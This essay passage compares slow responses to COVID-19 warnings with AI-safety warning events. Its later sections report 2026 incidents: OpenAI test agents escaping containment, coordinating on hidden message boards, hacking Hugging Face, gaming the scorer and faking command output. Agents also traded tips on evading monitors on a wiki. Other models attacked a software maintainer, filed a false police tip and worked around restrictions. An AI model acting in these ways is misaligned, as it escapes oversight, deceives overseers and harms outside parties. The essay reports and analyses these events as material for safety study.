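WHO could declare an emergency or not, so anyone who thought the danger serious but unproven had no middle option. According to the statement that WHO (2020) issued after the January meeting, several committee members considered it too early to declare an emergency, given the "restrictive and binary nature" of the decision, and asked for an intermediate level. In 2024 governments agreed to add a second level to the regulations, but they put it above the existing one, for emergencies that have spread widely or are likely to. The new level therefore doesn't help with uncertain early cases like the one that divided the committee.

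The declaration also required very little of governments. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2020) reminded them to share information and advised against restricting travel or trade. A country that held up travellers or goods for more than 24 hours had to send WHO its reasons within 48 hours. Governments therefore had to justify closing their borders, but not inaction. After a focal event, by contrast, officials usually have to defend inaction.

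The alarm was also familiar, because WHO had already declared five such emergencies, over swine flu, polio, Zika and two Ebola epidemics. Most rich countries had come through all five without a disaster at home, and critics had accused WHO of exaggerating swine flu. A European health minister therefore had some reason to expect that the sixth emergency would also mainly affect other countries.

It was easy to compare the virus with flu and be reassured. The virus arrived in flu season, caused similar symptoms, and had killed far fewer people than flu does in a normal year. On 9 March President Trump tweeted that 37,000 Americans had died of flu the year before, against 22 so far from the coronavirus. He had told the journalist Bob Woodward in a recorded interview on 7 February that the virus was deadlier than even a severe flu, so ignorance doesn't fully explain the comparison.

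The Panel gives two reasons for the lost month. Most governments did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond to it, and while the consequences were uncertain, "wait and see" looked less burdensome than action. *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics* (Cyprus Mail, 2021) reports that Lawrence Gostin, a specialist in global health law, thought the Panel's report was weak because it did not assign blame. Officials who expect no blame for waiting have less reason to act early in the next emergency.

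Governments seemed to respond much more strongly to the word "pandemic", although the regulations neither use nor define it. On 11 March Tedros said that the word changed neither the threat nor what countries should do, and that he was using it partly because of "alarming levels of inaction". *How Will COVID-19 Impact on the Governance of Global Health* credits the announcement with influencing declarations of emergency in most European countries. But Italy had locked down the day before, television was showing its hospitals filling up, and share prices were collapsing. On the evening of 11 March, Trump suspended most travel from Europe and the NBA suspended its season. Governments were already acting, so the word probably had less effect than the dates suggest.

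### What secret intelligence added

Erik Dahl holds that warnings succeed only when they are specific and leaders are receptive. His 2023 book, *The COVID-19 Intelligence Failure*, applies this theory to the pandemic. He found many general warnings. In January 2019, for example, US intelligence agencies told Congress that the country remained vulnerable to the next flu pandemic. But he found that specific warnings about the new virus were late and insufficient, that the Trump administration disliked scientific advice, and that the fragmented American public health system made matters worse.

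Secret intelligence seems to have contributed little in the first weeks. By the administration's account, intelligence officers first briefed Trump on the virus on 23 January, more than three weeks after ProMED publicly reported it. ABC News reported in April 2020 that a military medical intelligence centre had described an outbreak in Wuhan in November 2019, but the centre's director denied that such a report existed.

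Dahl's emphasis on receptive leaders fits the United States better than other countries. Governments with very different attitudes to scientific advice also delayed action through February. The problem must have been wider than one president's dislike of experts, and the Panel's explanation, that waiting seemed to do little harm, fits more of these cases.

### Tests that could not find local spread

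American officials had another reason to feel reassured because they were finding almost no local cases. Until 27 February, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended prioritising tests for people who had travelled from an affected area or been exposed to a known patient. Nearly all of the 59 cases the country had reported by then involved travel or a known patient, which was almost inevitable under that rule. A patient who had caught the virus from a stranger in Seattle did not qualify for a test, so few doctors could discover such a case.

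One case showed how the CDC's testing criteria could delay a diagnosis. On 19 February a woman from Solano County, California, arrived on a ventilator at a hospital in Sacramento. Doctors suspected a virus and asked for a coronavirus test, but they had to wait four days because she "did not fit the existing CDC criteria", according to a hospital memo reported by the San Mateo Daily Journal. She had not travelled or met a known patient. California announced her positive result on 26 February, and the CDC widened its criteria the next day.

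*Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington state* (Bedford, Greninger and colleagues, 2020) later used the virus's genome to estimate how much the rule had missed. The virus picks up about two mutations a month, so the differences between samples show roughly when they last had a common ancestor. Of 455 samples from Washington state, 384 belonged to one closely related group, whose ancestor dated from about 2 February (plausible range 22 January to 10 February). The virus had therefore been spreading around Seattle for three to six weeks before anyone detected a local case there on 28 February. *Estimating unobserved SARS-CoV-2 infections in the United States* (Perkins, Cavany and colleagues, 2020) calculated that officials may have detected fewer than 10% of locally acquired symptomatic infections nationwide over one month.

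In addition to the travel rule, faulty CDC test kits limited testing, leaving few laboratories able to test at all. The systems that track respiratory illness in emergency departments detected nothing unusual, because flu accounted for most of the patients, and another CDC study, *Evidence for Limited Early Spread of COVID-19 Within the United States*, concluded that there were too few infections before 28 February for those systems to detect. Testing everyone with a cough in January would also have found few infections. Bedford and colleagues examined 5,270 stored samples that a Seattle flu study had collected between 1 January and 20 February, and all were negative. The first positive sample dated from 21 February. In the Seattle area, wider testing might have given officials an extra week or so.

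### What a month of delay costs

A week matters because of how epidemics grow. If cases double every d days, then after t days

cases = starting cases × 2^(t/d).

If cases double every three days, they multiply about a thousandfold in a month, because thirty days contain ten doublings and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Bedford and colleagues estimated that the Washington outbreak doubled every 3.4 days, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 4.6. The table shows how many times larger an outbreak becomes during a delay.

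| Delay | Doubling every 2.6 days | Every 3 days | Every 3.4 days | Every 4.6 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 14 days | 42 | 25 | 17 | 8 |
| 30 days | about 3,000 | 1,024 | about 450 | about 90 |

A small uncertainty about the doubling time makes the future number of infections very uncertain, so sceptics can dispute any forecast. But even at the slowest rate in the table, a hundred infections become 9,000 within a month.

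Most of the growth also comes at the end. If an outbreak doubles every three days for a month, it is at 3% of its final size after fifteen days and at half after twenty-seven. Someone watching the totals sees very little for weeks before the catastrophe. Trump's comparison with flu is an example. Going from the 22 COVID-19 deaths he cited to the 37,000 flu deaths takes 10.7 doublings, or 32 days at three days each. The United States passed 37,000 COVID-19 deaths about forty days after his tweet.

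Reported cases are a poorer guide than deaths because they also depend on how many people get tested. In the two weeks before 11 March, reported cases outside China increased thirteenfold (WHO, 2020). That is 3.7 doublings, or one every 3.8 days, but some of the increase came from countries that had only just started testing.

Waiting for visible harm adds a hidden delay, because about two weeks pass between infection and intensive care. If infections double every three days, a government that acts when its hospitals start to fill faces about 25 times as many infections as there were when those patients caught the virus. Waiting can also rule out some responses. Suppose a health department can trace the contacts of 1,000 patients at a time. If it starts with ten patients, it has 6.6 doublings, or twenty days, before tracing fails and only a lockdown would work. Waiting made the eventual decision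 far more disruptive in this case, though it can be reasonable to put off a disruptive decision until the evidence improves.

The formula exaggerates the effect of acting a week earlier, because people began to stay at home before they were ordered to, and measures don't stop growth at once. Sen Pei and colleagues at Columbia University estimated in 2020 that starting American restrictions one week earlier would have prevented about half of the roughly 65,000 deaths up to 3 May, compared with the four-fifths that a fivefold reduction would have prevented.

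### The places that moved early

In the early hours of 31 December 2019, an official at Taiwan's disease control agency read an internet post that relayed Li Wenliang's messages to his colleagues. That same day, inspectors began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers before anyone got off. Taiwan opened its epidemic command centre on 20 January, the day before it confirmed its first case, and restricted mask exports that month. It ended 2020 with seven COVID-19 deaths in a population of more than 23 million.

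A rumour triggered Taiwan's response, before anyone had confirmed that the disease was new or that it passed between people. In its email to WHO, Taiwan mentioned at least seven cases of atypical pneumonia and said that the patients were in isolation. Taiwanese officials later said that any health professional would have taken this as a hint of contagion, while WHO replied that the email did not mention contagion. Both described the email accurately but differed in what they were prepared to infer from it. Taiwan had suffered badly from SARS in 2003, after China had concealed the extent of that outbreak, so it put little trust in official reassurance from Wuhan.

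The first response also took little effort. Officials could send inspectors onto a few planes without believing that a pandemic was coming, and they added more demanding measures as the evidence grew. Hong Kong and Singapore behaved similarly, and by 3 January ProMED's *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2020) carried notices from both. South Korea had lost 38 people to MERS, another coronavirus disease, in 2015. On 27 January 2020, when it had four confirmed cases of COVID-19, its health officials called in medical companies and promised rapid approval for tests.

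An early decision did not guarantee a good result. On 31 January, the day after WHO's declaration, Italy declared a state of emergency and stopped flights from China, and the United States declared a public health emergency and barred most foreigners who had recently been in China. But these measures targeted travel from China, and the virus soon arrived by other routes. Bedford and colleagues note that most of the early samples from New York resembled viruses circulating in Europe. New Zealand locked down only on 25 March, later than Italy, and still eliminated the virus within months because few people there had caught it. Whether a decision comes too late depends on how far the virus has already spread locally, and a government needs reliable measurements to know that.

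### Krakovna's comparison with a gradual takeoff

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna argued that the pandemic had given society time to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree that there was a problem, but that most institutions had wasted it. She used this to question the common expectation that a gradual AI takeoff would be safer than a sudden one because it would give society that same time.

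The lessons of SARS did not transfer well to a virus that people could spread without symptoms, and lessons from weaker AI systems may transfer just as badly to stronger ones. Western countries had at least a month's warning in which to buy protective equipment and prepare tests. Most did neither, although these were cheap precautions against a tangible and widely recognised danger. Agreement on the need to act also came late. People were still calling the virus "overblown" in March, and they looked prudent while those who wanted early action seemed to be panicking. Krakovna expected AI to follow the same pattern, with each advance dismissed as not real AI. She concluded that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved.

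Her first point needs qualifying, because the early movers, places that SARS or MERS had hit, did learn from those outbreaks. The Independent Panel found that they quickly adapted their old plans to the new virus. Countries that had only read about SARS mostly didn't learn from it. Likewise, a country struck by a serious AI incident may learn from it while other countries change little.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the comparison was too pessimistic. He expected the underlying causes of dangerous AI behaviour to stay much the same as systems grew stronger, whereas the pandemic had brought new problems, such as a worldwide mask shortage. When others objected that governments had also failed at problems they understood well, he agreed that novelty did not excuse the governments. He also thought the aim with AI was to prevent dangerous systems from ever running, while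 nobody can entirely prevent new diseases. Krakovna answered that better laboratory safety and less contact with wild animals could prevent some of them.

Shah's most important objection was that most institutions had acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March, which was too slow for a virus but would be ample for a takeoff lasting years. He conceded, however, that AI might never produce a specific crisis that made governments act faster, which weakens his objection considerably. Many governments moved within days once Italian hospitals were overwhelmed, so the two months mostly measure how long the virus took to cause visible harm, rather than time spent deliberating. If a takeoff took years to cause such harm, governments might wait years to act.

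Matthew Barnett, who also replied, thought the pandemic resembled a fast takeoff more than a slow one, because the virus had appeared suddenly and for months only careful analysis could show that it was worse than flu. He argued that the effects of advanced AI would be as obvious as those of cars, since AI would be doing much of the world's work before the situation became dangerous. Krakovna partly agreed. She thought the events of 2020 were most relevant to a takeoff lasting months, and the poor preparation before 2020 was most relevant to a slower one. But she doubted that obvious effects would lead people to expect more powerful systems, since even if every home had a robot, some owners would say that theirs was not trying to take over the world.

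Another reply predicted that AI risk would become a partisan issue, and that dangerous systems would easily find human allies to obstruct a response. Masks and vaccines soon became partisan issues in the United States. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, an essay written after the acute phase of the pandemic, also predicts politicisation and misinformation. Its main advice is to expect a middling outcome, in which societies get by with partial solutions and never eliminate the problem. A critic replied that nobody knows what the middling outcome is for AI. If most possible outcomes are fatal, the median one is too. COVID-19 killed well under 1% of humanity, so experience with it cannot settle that dispute.

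A review of Krakovna's post, written after the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021, endorsed the analogy and added examples. Britain had delayed a lockdown against an earlier variant to avoid cancelling Christmas, and some countries responded to Omicron with travel bans when it was already spreading at home. The reviewer also noted that the virus might have come from a laboratory, but that this possibility had prompted no significant move to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. In May 2025, more than five years after the Wuhan notices, President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for such research.

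The reviewer saw some improvement, since governments had generally responded faster to Omicron than to the original virus. By then they had been through several waves of the same disease in two years, and they could use tests and daily death counts to see when each new wave began.

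## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: a visible event with a disputed meaning

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. The intrusion came closer to a focal event than any earlier failure of an AI system because it was sudden, Hugging Face disclosed it publicly, and OpenAI soon admitted responsibility. But while governments that faced Omicron knew from previous waves what rising case numbers meant, nobody had comparable experience of a company's models breaking out.

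### Eight weeks before anyone recognised it

The test measured how well models could exploit flaws in software. To see their full ability, OpenAI ran it without some of the safeguards on its public products. Each agent, a copy of a model with its own task, was supposed to work offline and alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to May, when agents in training began to leave one another messages on an internal software service. In late May an internal team saw an agent doing this, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

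On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the improvised message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 4 July the agents overloaded the software service and it failed. The security team opened an incident, closed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the service, which accidentally wiped the message board. Those in charge did not know the board existed or why it mattered. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

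They broke into Hugging Face over the following weekend. Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days, partly with its own AI, and announced it on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, but it did not know which model was involved. It supposed that an attacker had either bypassed the restrictions on a commercial model or used a freely available one without any. It had already reported the matter to the police.

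In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reconstructed OpenAI's side from a talk the company gave at a security conference in August. OpenAI did not yet know that its own models were responsible when it asked Hugging Face on 16 July whether the breach had affected it. On 19 July it discovered that agents had broken into part of its network. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that the agents had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI then realised that the attacker was its own models, and told the public on 21 July.

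About eight weeks had passed since the internal team first saw the messages. As in Washington and Hawaii in 1941, different people had seen different parts of the evidence. In another post, Willison (2026) sympathised with OpenAI because only a tiny subset of the agents in training had been leaving messages. But OpenAI wrote that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

OpenAI already had software that reads the reasoning its models write out as they work and flags misconduct, but it did not run this software on the tests in question. It estimates that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate may be generous, because it is for the version in use in August, and by then OpenAI had improved its monitoring, knowing about the incident. Even so, the failure to run the software resembles the gap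 in U-2 flights over western Cuba in September 1962.

### From a break-in to a "warning shot"

At first the intrusion was a crime with an unknown culprit. Hugging Face drew a lesson for network defenders, advising them to keep a capable AI model of their own ready. Commercial models had refused to help analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

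In its admission, OpenAI (2026) described the event in security terms, calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident", and said the models had gone to extreme lengths to pass a test. It concluded mainly that safety and security must keep pace with what models can do. The next day Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, asked whether the event would finally lead to AI safety regulation. By 24 July an OpenAI spokesperson was calling it "an important moment for AI safety", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On 26 August the company adopted the phrase "warning shot" and described the behaviour as misalignment, meaning that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people who built or use it.

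Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) had used the same phrase in July to warn of a different danger, that hospitals, banks and utilities would soon face attackers equipped with such models. The two dangers need different remedies. If the main threat is hackers with powerful AI, defenders need powerful AI quickly, and Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, responded to the incident by calling for broad access for every defender. But running more models sooner increases the danger if the models themselves are the threat. In the week after the admission, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington pressing for a speedy rollout of the company's latest model.

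Much of the evidence for misalignment came from outside investigators. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack. People had previously believed that one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

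The investigators also found that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how to fool the test's automatic scorer, not to get the test's solutions, as OpenAI had said in July. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read about the test online and wrongly concluded that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

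Some of the agents' written reasoning is hard to explain as a simple malfunction. One agent noted that it should not do unauthorised harm to a real company and paused, but it went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the board. A few others described the activity as unethical and refused to take part.

Sceptics had good points too. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* took the event seriously but listed mitigating factors: a hacking test naturally suggests hacking, OpenAI had removed some of the usual restraints, and it may have set up the environment badly. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that a system connected to a software download service was never truly sealed. Cris Thomas, a security specialist quoted in *OpenAI* (Muncaster, 2026), blamed the people who designed the experiment and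 kept it running after the warning signs.

OpenAI's figures support part of this case. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. The trouble was concentrated among agents whose tasks may have been impossible. In later trials, models attacked the surrounding infrastructure less than one-hundredth as often when OpenAI ran them with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

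These figures show that ordinary precautions would have helped a great deal. The underlying tendency could still be harmful, because a company that runs enough agents can expect some attempts even after a hundredfold reduction. OpenAI also found that it had rewarded similar cheating during training, so the tendency did not begin with a badly designed test. Poor containment as the reason the agents got out and misalignment as the reason they tried can both be right, which made the incident easy to use for different purposes, as Birkland came to expect of focusing events.

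### Whether anyone should have been surprised

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, asked whether people should have seen the incident coming. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thought it matched people's predictions even more closely than he had imagined it might. Digital Spirits, in *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, was surprised mainly that others were surprised, and pointed to an earlier attack on a water utility. The attackers in that case had not planned to interfere with the physical equipment until Claude, which they were using, identified it as a target.

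The intrusion had other precedents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had recently documented dozens of cases, across all the major AI companies, of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions. In April Anthropic had disclosed that a model called Mythos had gained access it was not supposed to have. The company found out when a researcher having lunch in a park received an email from the model. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while". On 20 July, a day before its admission, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), about another internal model. OpenAI had paused access to that model after new kinds of failure.

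An incident of this type was easier to expect than one of this size. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, knew from the start that several models were involved but had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately. She did not expect hundreds of agents to divide up the work, or some to sacrifice their own results to gather information for the others. The agents also faked command results in more than 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that the investigators received, apparently to test a way of fooling the scorer. Greenblatt reports that the agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive people, but the same methods could mislead a human investigator.

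The intrusion does little to bring the worried and the sceptical closer together. People who already thought such models would cheat and break rules saw it as confirmation, while those who blamed a careless test saw it mostly as evidence about OpenAI. Rosenberg and colleagues found the same problem with most of the events that their worried and sceptical forecasters considered.

In August, Cotra called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last clear one. But on 6 November, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discussed METR's finding that AI capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before. She called this finding the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years, and "much bigger" than the attack.

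She had reason to rank them that way. The intrusion showed what badly contained models might do, but little about how soon much stronger ones would follow. If capabilities double in half the time, developers have half as long to fix each new kind of failure before the models become too capable for the fix to work. Legislators could still understand the intrusion much more easily, because break-ins are familiar.

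### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI itself made the clearest decisions. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was delaying its next major model, which had not been involved in the intrusion. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models intended for release. The company used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold.

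OpenAI attributed its new safeguards to both the intrusion and Astra's abilities, so the slowdown can't be credited to the attack alone. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought the pause was a good sign and a possible model for the future. She argued that pacing should mean giving laboratories as much time as they need to meet reasonable safety standards. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that there was no guarantee OpenAI or Anthropic would take enough time, given the market pressure to move on.

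A less conspicuous change may matter more. Responders must now pause any activity that sets off one of the most severe alerts, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the on-call staff let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule reverses the burden of proof, which makes sense because stopping a test for an afternoon does much less harm than another break-in.

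OpenAI paused work again on 20 September. By its account in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. When agents gained internet access in May, nobody halted the work. This time OpenAI paused without another break-in at an outside company, so it had evidently become much more willing to act on weak evidence. The September incident also shows that the company's August measures had not reliably kept research models offline.

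Frontier training at OpenAI now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. The 35 seconds begin only when a person or system gives the order. The delay in July came before that point, because for weeks nobody understood that there was anything to stop.

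### Incidents that fewer people saw

Another case involving OpenAI's agents suggests how the intrusion might have gone if its victim had been unwilling to speak. For roughly two months in 2026, agents used a dormant German programming wiki as a message board. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents traded advice on cheating, hacking and avoiding human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted instructions for finding a backup. *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that outside researchers reconstructed the deleted pages and found about 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

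OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September, after Reuters reported it. Employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, though OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. The company said the industry had no standard for disclosing this kind of misbehaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* found some merit in this excuse, since even the European reporting rules are poorly suited to cases where a model misbehaves without a security breach or measurable harm.

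In July, the blogger linch had already suspected in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace* that the public learned of the intrusion partly because Hugging Face disclosed it first. The wiki case strengthens that suspicion. The agents behaved similarly there, but the wiki was dormant and had no security team to investigate or customers to inform.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in July, while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute published its findings in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and said that no harm had resulted. When it replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often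 after being told that the target was a real, unrelated person. Yet when asked separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but their output more often included statements that they were being tested. They may have behaved better because they detected the test, so the improvement is weaker evidence than it looks. For the same reason, future tests may be less able to produce a trigger.

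On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. In one case, in July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

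In the last case, a public authority had the evidence in its inbox from the first day. A false tip from an AI looks like any other false tip, and strange edits to an old wiki look like vandalism. The people who received the tip or saw the edits had no reason to connect them with a test at an AI company. Hugging Face could recognise an autonomous agent because it works with AI and had the log of more than 17,000 events to analyse.

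Public attention did bring other cases to light. In the weeks after the intrusion, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing, Axios reported in August. These disclosures gave outsiders a better idea of how widespread the problem was, although the companies still chose what to reveal.

### Who had to decide

The intrusion did much of what a trigger does. It showed the public that AI agents could leave a test and attack an outside company without anyone directing them to. It also made that fact common knowledge among people who follow AI, first in July and again in late August. According to Platformer, the outside investigators' 91-page report revived the subject within hours.

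The intrusion all but forced OpenAI to change course, but it did not force officials to. thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* reproduces an exchange in which a reporter asked whether Hugging Face had come up when Altman met members of Congress in late July, and was told "not really". An official described the White House's part in the Astra delay to Axios by saying that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration. Several state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve evidence, and Alabama's sent a subpoena. Two members of Congress wrote to ask whether OpenAI knew of similar cases, and one of them said the company refused to answer. Asking what had happened was a reasonable first step, but it did not commit these officials to a view of what should happen to AI development.

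The harm was also small enough to let them wait. The agents took a limited amount of private data, and Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. Unlike Lehman's collapse, the intrusion did not reduce the value of anyone's savings. Kennedy had announced beforehand what missiles in Cuba would mean, but no official had done the same for an escape from a test, so waiting broke no promise. The case went first to the police and then to state attorneys general. They are used to looking for someone to hold responsible for a past offence, and it is not their job to decide how fast a technology should advance.

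Anyone in government who did want to decide would have had to rely heavily on evidence that OpenAI chose to release. The company limited the METR and Redwood investigation to the agents' behaviour in the attack, and nearly all the data covered 7 to 13 July. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response, or the break-in to its own network after 13 July. They took no payment, and Greenblatt praised the release of raw reasoning transcripts as an excellent precedent. But David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the companies' goodwill for future access, and he wanted dozens of fully independent people to have as much time as they needed. In 1962, by contrast, the United States could send its own plane to photograph San Cristóbal, and the Soviet Union could not choose the dates covered.

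## Anthropic's twofold-acceleration threshold: a trigger defined in advance and hard to read

A new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's public account of how it will handle the risks of stronger models, took effect in July 2026. It defines in advance a pace of AI progress that should count as a warning. Cotra summarises the definition as two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, it must be plausible that the speed-up comes from AI automating that research rather than from faster growth in computing power or some other input.

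The first condition sets an acceleration factor of 2, meaning that progress is twice as fast as in an earlier baseline period. The second condition exists because progress can speed up for ordinary reasons. A company that buys far more chips may improve its models faster for a while, but the speedup ends when the money runs out. But if the models are helping to build better models, each improvement may lead to another.

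METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls this an early warning threshold. Neither condition limits the pace of progress or calls for a pause, and METR thought Anthropic could have crossed the threshold while the risk of catastrophe was still low. The main effect of crossing it is that Anthropic can no longer assume that AI does little to speed up research when it argues that its models are safe. OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts is much stricter because it makes a pause the default response.

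Kennedy's line in September 1962 was easy to apply once he had the photographs. Anthropic's threshold is harder to apply because someone has to decide what counts as overall capability, which earlier period was the fastest, and how much of the change is due to AI.

### Nine months of estimates

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any weaker model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR criticised for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. The company had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests had shown the model's limits and nobody had reported the model automating an important field.

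METR's more important objection was that the report overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research well before it could do all the work itself. The July threshold covers that case.

Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page report, noted that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently. Anthropic's best tests had saturated, meaning models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer measure how much better a new model was.

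Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate there was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", fit that figure but would have fit 1.3 equally well. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

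Anthropic's published estimates then approached the line.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public report | Below 2 |
| August | Anthropic's private report | Just below 2, plausibly above |
| Late September | Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Early November | Anthropic's filing for its sale of shares | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
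| 5 November | METR's assessment | About 2 |
| 10 November | Anthropic's amended filing | Threshold met, on expectation |

The figures show that a company can have a private estimate of almost exactly 2 in August and announce three months later that it has met the threshold, without any single event in between. Progress did not necessarily speed up between August and November, because the figures come from different measures and the September figure is only a lower bound.

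### How METR measured the pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study so far of whether a company's AI is speeding up its research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main facts. METR spent eleven weeks on the study, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time researchers. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

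The researchers did not try the unreleased models themselves, but they had the models' scores and the dates when most employees could start using them. The dates matter because a model can help build its successor for months before the public hears of it, so an outsider who plots only public releases sees the trend late.

METR's published estimate relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many tests into one score. No single test can cover several years of progress, because early models fail nearly all of a hard test and later models pass nearly all of an easy one. Epoch AI's method gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and assumes that

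expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

where s is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models that took different tests can still be compared, provided that enough other models took both.

Saturated tests make the index less reliable. With s = 1, a rise from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to a model's estimated capability, while a rise from 98% to 99% adds 0.70, about eighteen times as much. A few wrongly marked answers could produce the second rise. Bot Mutiny notes that METR listed the growing saturation of Anthropic's tests among the reasons it could be mistaken.

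The scale also has no natural unit, so nobody can check whether ten points at the top represent as much progress as ten points at the bottom. Stretching the top of the scale would make steady progress look like acceleration.

In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it reflected only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

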